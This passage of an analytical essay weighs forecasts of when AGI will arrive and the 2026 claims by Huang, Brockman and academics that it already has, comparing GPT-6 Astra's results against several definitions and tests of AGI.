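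Most of these results depend on METR's report or on data from the same company, so they provide little independent confirmation. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence because it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take the key number largely on trust, and one sceptic complained that the published report "is missing too much".

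Some people who accept the evidence still think the group draws too strong a conclusion from it. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

### Will the last abilities take the longest?

Progress will probably slow near the end of the scale, because developers have already made the gains that their methods produce easily, and the abilities still missing are disproportionately the difficult ones. *A Definition of AGI* observes that models do best where they can draw on vast amounts of training data, as in general knowledge and mathematics. But no amount of such data gives a model with fixed weights a lasting memory of new events, such as last Tuesday's meeting. METR's estimate doesn't rule out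 this slowdown, because it measures progress by scores on well-specified tests, which companies can improve quickly without finding a new way to build memory.

However, progress on an ability can look stalled until shortly before a model acquires it. Memory storage scores could jump as suddenly as ARC-AGI-3 scores did in 2026, because a score of zero means only that a model hasn't yet passed any of the tests, whether much work remains or little.

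AI also does a growing share of the research that might close the gap. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures showing that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. AI research may be easier to automate than most work because it is almost entirely digital, often has clear measures of success and takes place inside the companies that know most about automating it.

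These figures measure how much work AI does, but people can still be the bottleneck when AI does a lot of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If those tasks hold up a project, extra effort on other tasks saves little time.

If the AGI Score followed its straight line until November 2026 and then rose 1.7 times as fast, it would reach 100% around March 2028, about 11 months earlier than if it stayed on the line. That is a far smaller change than the choice of average made. The same calculation gives no date for storage alone, because its rate of improvement is zero, and 1.7 times zero is still zero. Faster research could lead to a method for lasting memory sooner, so a date in 2027 or 2028 is possible, but we cannot tell from the scores of GPT-4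 and GPT-5 how likely that is.

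## Has artificial general intelligence already been reached?

In 2026, several prominent people said that AGI already existed. Some of them run companies that profit from AI, and others are academics with no product to sell. Most of their critics agreed that the systems were impressive but denied that they were AGI.

### What Huang and Brockman claimed

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, first claimed that AGI had been achieved in an interview that the podcaster Lex Fridman released on 22 March 2026. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO*, reports that Fridman defined AGI as a system that could essentially do Huang's job, by starting a technology company and running it successfully until it was worth more than $1 billion. Fridman asked whether that was five, ten or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

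Huang then narrowed his claim, noting that Fridman had said a billion but "you didn't say forever". He had in mind an AI agent launching an app that would be an instant success and fade after a couple of months. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. This implies that AI could not do Huang's own job of running Nvidia.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was more cautious that spring. He described himself as "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. He expected AGI within a couple of years and thought its abilities would still be uneven, but that it would have a minimum level of competence at almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. His percentage was an impression and did not come from a test.

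He went further when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Information Age reports that he predicted people would one day look back and decide that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. AGI Society quotes him telling the newsletter Stratechery, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived and that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips.

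OpenAI did not formally claim that AGI had arrived, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the claim is missing from the launch materials. When Brockman shared Huang's post, he left open whether the AGI era began with "this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here.

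OpenAI's own figures show that Astra fell short of the standard Brockman had described in spring. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate multi-step work. A model that was competent at almost every task on a computer would do much better. The blog Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left out OpenAI's own test of economic work. Because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by such work, that result would have been more relevant than most of those OpenAI published.

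Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But in his first reaction to the model, quoted by the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called Astra "pretty impressive". He was also pleased that it built symbolic models of the world, an approach he had championed for nearly a decade.

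Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at some trivial task an eight-year-old can do. Brockman might agree, since he had said in spring that AI still struggled with some very basic tasks. The two men disagree less about what Astra can do than about whether an AGI may have such gaps. Walsh expects an AGI to match every human cognitive ability, while Brockman accepts a system with uneven abilities if its weakest results are good enough.

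Huang and Brockman both had money at stake, because Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI was preparing to offer its shares to the public. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make their claims false.

### The academic case

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, four academics with no such stake had already argued that AGI was here. They were two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in the journal *Nature*, answered their own question with a yes. People recognise general intelligence in one another without a single decisive test, and the four proposed to judge machines in the same way, by increasingly demanding evidence. Johnson describes their three tiers:

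- The *Turing-test level* requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The *expert level* requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The *superhuman level* requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that leading language models had reached the first two levels. They did not require the superhuman level, because hardly any humans reach it.

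Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the date even earlier. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had arrived with the language models of the time, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains that Agüera y Arcas counts even a barely articulate model as AGI if it is general, whereas most definitions also require a minimum level of ability, which the 2023 models did not reach.

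In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and his co-authors replied to the *Nature* commentary, accusing Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI had historically meant and of confusing success at individual, often well-known tasks with intelligence. The objection about well-known tasks has weakened since then, because AI systems have solved major open problems in mathematics, whose solutions they could not have memorised. Marcus and his co-authors also hold that statistical approximation is not intelligence, however sophisticated it becomes. If so, no test result could show that a language model was intelligent, and the argument would be about how the model works instead of what it can do.

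A better objection is that expertise is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person, because machines' abilities are more uneven. The leading models of spring 2026 could solve olympiad problems but could not reliably read a clock or remember the previous week. Chen and colleagues' method of judging machines as we judge people therefore works only if testers check ordinary abilities separately.

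The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. A person with severe amnesia is still generally intelligent in the everyday sense, but would score zero for long-term memory storage and so could not get 100% on the AGI Score. Chen and colleagues may therefore be right that current models have general intelligence, even though these models do not match a well-educated adult.

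The AI researcher Joscha Bach objects to how the models learned. In his view, a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. That is a standard of superhuman efficiency, but it explains why someone can admire what a model does and still refuse to call it AGI.

### Astra against seventy years of tests

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published a review of the September claims a week after Astra's launch. Neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Since no test has general acceptance either, the Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. They include the following:

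- In Alan Turing's *imitation game* of 1950, a machine has to converse like a person.
- In the *Lovelace Test*, it has to create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it.
- In the *Coffee Test*, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, it has to make coffee in a stranger's home.
- In the *Robot Student Test*, it has to take university classes and earn a degree.
- In the *Employment Test*, proposed by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, it has to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay.

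The review also lists more technical measures, including a test that automatically generates new environments and works for agents of any speed, and benchmarks for robots, self-driving cars and automated scientific discovery.

Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the Society separated direct tests of Astra from results of earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test. The direct tests included ARC-AGI-3 (the games without instructions) and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which Astra scored 97.6%. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some other abilities.

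The Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI. This is weaker than concluding that Astra is not AGI, because Astra may have abilities that nobody has tested. The gaps also matter more for some definitions than for others. Astra cannot make coffee without a robot, but failing the Coffee Test would not count against it under the well-educated-adult definition, which leaves out physical skill.

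The Society also refused to credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which another model had found. If one system could be credited with another's results, a company with one system that proves theorems, another that drives cars and a third that folds laundry could appear to have a general system, although each was narrow. Using evidence from earlier GPT models to judge Astra is a milder form of the same problem, because a new model usually keeps most of its predecessor's skills. If an older GPT could pass for a person in conversation, Astra probably can too. But a proof by a stronger model doesn't show that a weaker one could have found it.

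### Ten tasks, eight to pass

One item on the Society's list is the subject of a bet. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and a deadline of the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI systems can do eight of the tasks by then, and Brundage will give $20,000 if they can't. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to take the bet on financial grounds alone. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

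They set the tasks at three levels of human ability:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write engaging obituaries and short biographies without inventing facts; and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
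- **The most accomplished people:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide the result. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on progress in robotics.

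Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so to reach eight, AI must do at least two that are beyond nearly everyone. A well-educated adult would fail badly, so Brundage could lose his bet even if an AI matched such a person. He could also win it with an AI that falls short of that level, because none of the tasks tests whether the system remembers the film a week later.

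In September, Marcus counted one or two tasks that Astra could do. Early in 2025 he had predicted that no single system would manage more than four by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Nobody appears to have published an independent count since.

Marcus's figure now looks slightly low for AI as a whole, because there is good evidence for three tasks:

- **New games:** Astra and its successors learned nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, although commercial video games are longer and often need quick reactions.
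- **Checking proofs:** Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could verify. Marcus and Brundage later softened the task by limiting it to proofs that rest on mathematics already in computer-readable libraries, or easily traced back to it. The AI would have to translate 20 out of 20 such papers from different areas.
- **Discoveries:** The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the Navier–Stokes result are among the most important in modern mathematics. The judges would still have to decide whether a proof counts as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery, and whether the people involved did little enough.

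The judges may accept results from more than one system, so OpenAI's internal model could help Brundage win even though its proof is not evidence about Astra. A few good examples would not be enough for the films, novels, obituaries, briefs and code, because those tasks require reliability or no invented facts. Success with the books and screenplays depends on the judges' taste. Even with three successes, AI would need five more in a little over a year.

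### Five definitions, five verdicts

The table applies the main definitions of AGI to the best systems of late 2026.

| Definition | Threshold | Best evidence | Verdict | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-educated adult | 100% on the AGI Score | GPT-5 scored 57%; later models have no full score, but those of spring 2026 still had gaps in memory and clock reading | Not met, almost certainly | Whether an AGI may have any serious gap |
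| Levels of AGI ("Competent AGI") | At least the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Expert-level programming and mathematics; less certain on projects lasting weeks | Not measured | Which tasks belong on the list |
| Median on every faculty | Above the median adult in all ten faculties | No published profile of a real system | Not measured | Whether one small shortfall should matter |
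| Skill acquisition | Learns any skill a human can, as efficiently | 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games | Not measured beyond small games | Whether the games represent other skills |
| Most economically valuable work | Outperforms people at more than half of such work | 41.3% of a selected set of freelance projects | Not met | Whether physical work counts |

A system fails the well-educated-adult definition if it misses a single mark, so the verdict would be "not met" at 99% as well as at 60%. The "not met" verdict on the economic definition depends mostly on physical work and on jobs that involve dealing with people, which the tests leave out. If the charter covered only work on a computer, the verdict would be "not measured", because nobody has tested AI on a representative sample of that work.

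People who say that AGI has arrived usually rely on a definition with a lower threshold than any in the table. Forrester, a consultancy, calls Astra "competent AGI", almost the same label as one in the Levels of AGI grid. But Forrester requires only that a system act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", while Morris and colleagues would put a system limited to one domain in the grid's narrow column. Diario TI reports that Forrester's analysts concede Astra's learning lasts only one session and its collaboration is unreliable.

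Better technology could resolve some of these disputes. If a model gained a dependable memory, Walsh and Brockman would have one less gap to disagree about. But whether nursing belongs in a definition of AGI depends on what people want the term to mean, so no improvement in AI can settle it.

### How to judge a claim

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a procedure for such cases. A judge scores the definition behind a claim as low, partial or high on five criteria, then examines who controls the definition and who benefits from it. The judge does not add up the scores, because a total would hide the weak points.

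Huang's September statement included no definition to score, but Fridman supplied one for Huang's claim in March. The last column of the table shows one way to apply the criteria to that definition, though another judge might score it differently.

| Criterion | What the judge asks | Fridman's definition, as Huang applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Could competent people agree on whether a system has passed? | Partial: they could check a company's value, but not how much human help to allow |
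| Generality | Must the system succeed across a broad set of fields fixed in advance, or in conditions it was not prepared for? | Low: for Huang, one viral app was enough |
| Autonomy | Is it clear whether the system must set its own goals? | Partial: running a company implies independence, but neither man said how much |
| Comparison | Is the standard for success precise? | Partial: $1 billion is precise, but the length of time is not |
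| Stability | Does the rule keep its meaning over time? | Low: Huang decided that a brief success would do while he was answering |
| Control (no score) | Who wrote the rule, who gains, who certifies the result, who can check or appeal, and who may change the rule? | Fridman wrote it, but Huang, whose company sells AI chips, interpreted it and declared it met, with no outside check |

Even someone who accepts this definition should reject the claim, because the AI-built company Huang described was hypothetical.

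The paper's example is the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a loose performance-based definition, which lets the claimant choose the tasks. It failed under the Levels of AGI grid, the AGI Score and the learning view, and it could not be judged under the economic view without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The claim sounds convincing because it uses the phrase "well-educated adult" from Hendrycks and colleagues, but it replaces their ten abilities with "many" tasks.

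No one has independently tested the procedure. A single author chose the definitions, scored them and worked through the example, and acknowledges that other judges need to test whether they would reach similar scores. The procedure also suits only some purposes. A contract or a law needs a clear verdict, but a safety regulator may prefer a rule that gives an early warning, even if it also raises some false alarms.

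### Should researchers drop the term?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think a better definition would not solve the problem. They accept that researchers disagree, but object that the term "AGI" can make a disagreement about goals look like a technical question. For example, one laboratory may want to automate office work while another wants to understand how learning works. Both can say they are pursuing AGI, although success for one might be of no use to the other. Researchers also disagree about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean, but many now openly treat these as contested ideas that involve values.

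Blili-Hamelin and colleagues identify several ways the term makes research worse. Money, luck or publicity can determine which goals researchers pursue, as when laboratories compete for the top score on a benchmark that predicts little about real use. They doubt that even the ARC-AGI tests avoid this problem. They also describe "generality debt", in which developers use a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. A company that builds a medical tool has to decide which patients it should help and which errors are acceptable, but one that builds a general assistant can postpone those decisions until people are already asking it for medical advice.

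They would replace the single goal with several specific ones and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. Marcus also doubts that AGI is the right goal for now. R&D World reports that his favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which is built only to predict the structure of proteins and other molecules.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument is convincing about research goals, but less so about the term. If a society wants to know whether machines can do the full range of human mental work, it needs a name for that milestone, whether or not anyone should aim for it. Dropping the term would not remove the vagueness. Altman told an interviewer that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", which is no easier to test. If the shared goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest, "supporting and benefiting human beings", became a slogan,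 companies could claim to achieve it with even less evidence.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that some supporters of AGI as a goal avoid the illusion of consensus. They cite Morris and colleagues, who call for research into the disagreements behind the definitions. Anyone who announces AGI could more simply name the definition they are using. Critics cannot check a bare statement that AGI has arrived, but they could test a claim such as "Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work," which is false on the evidence of late 2026.
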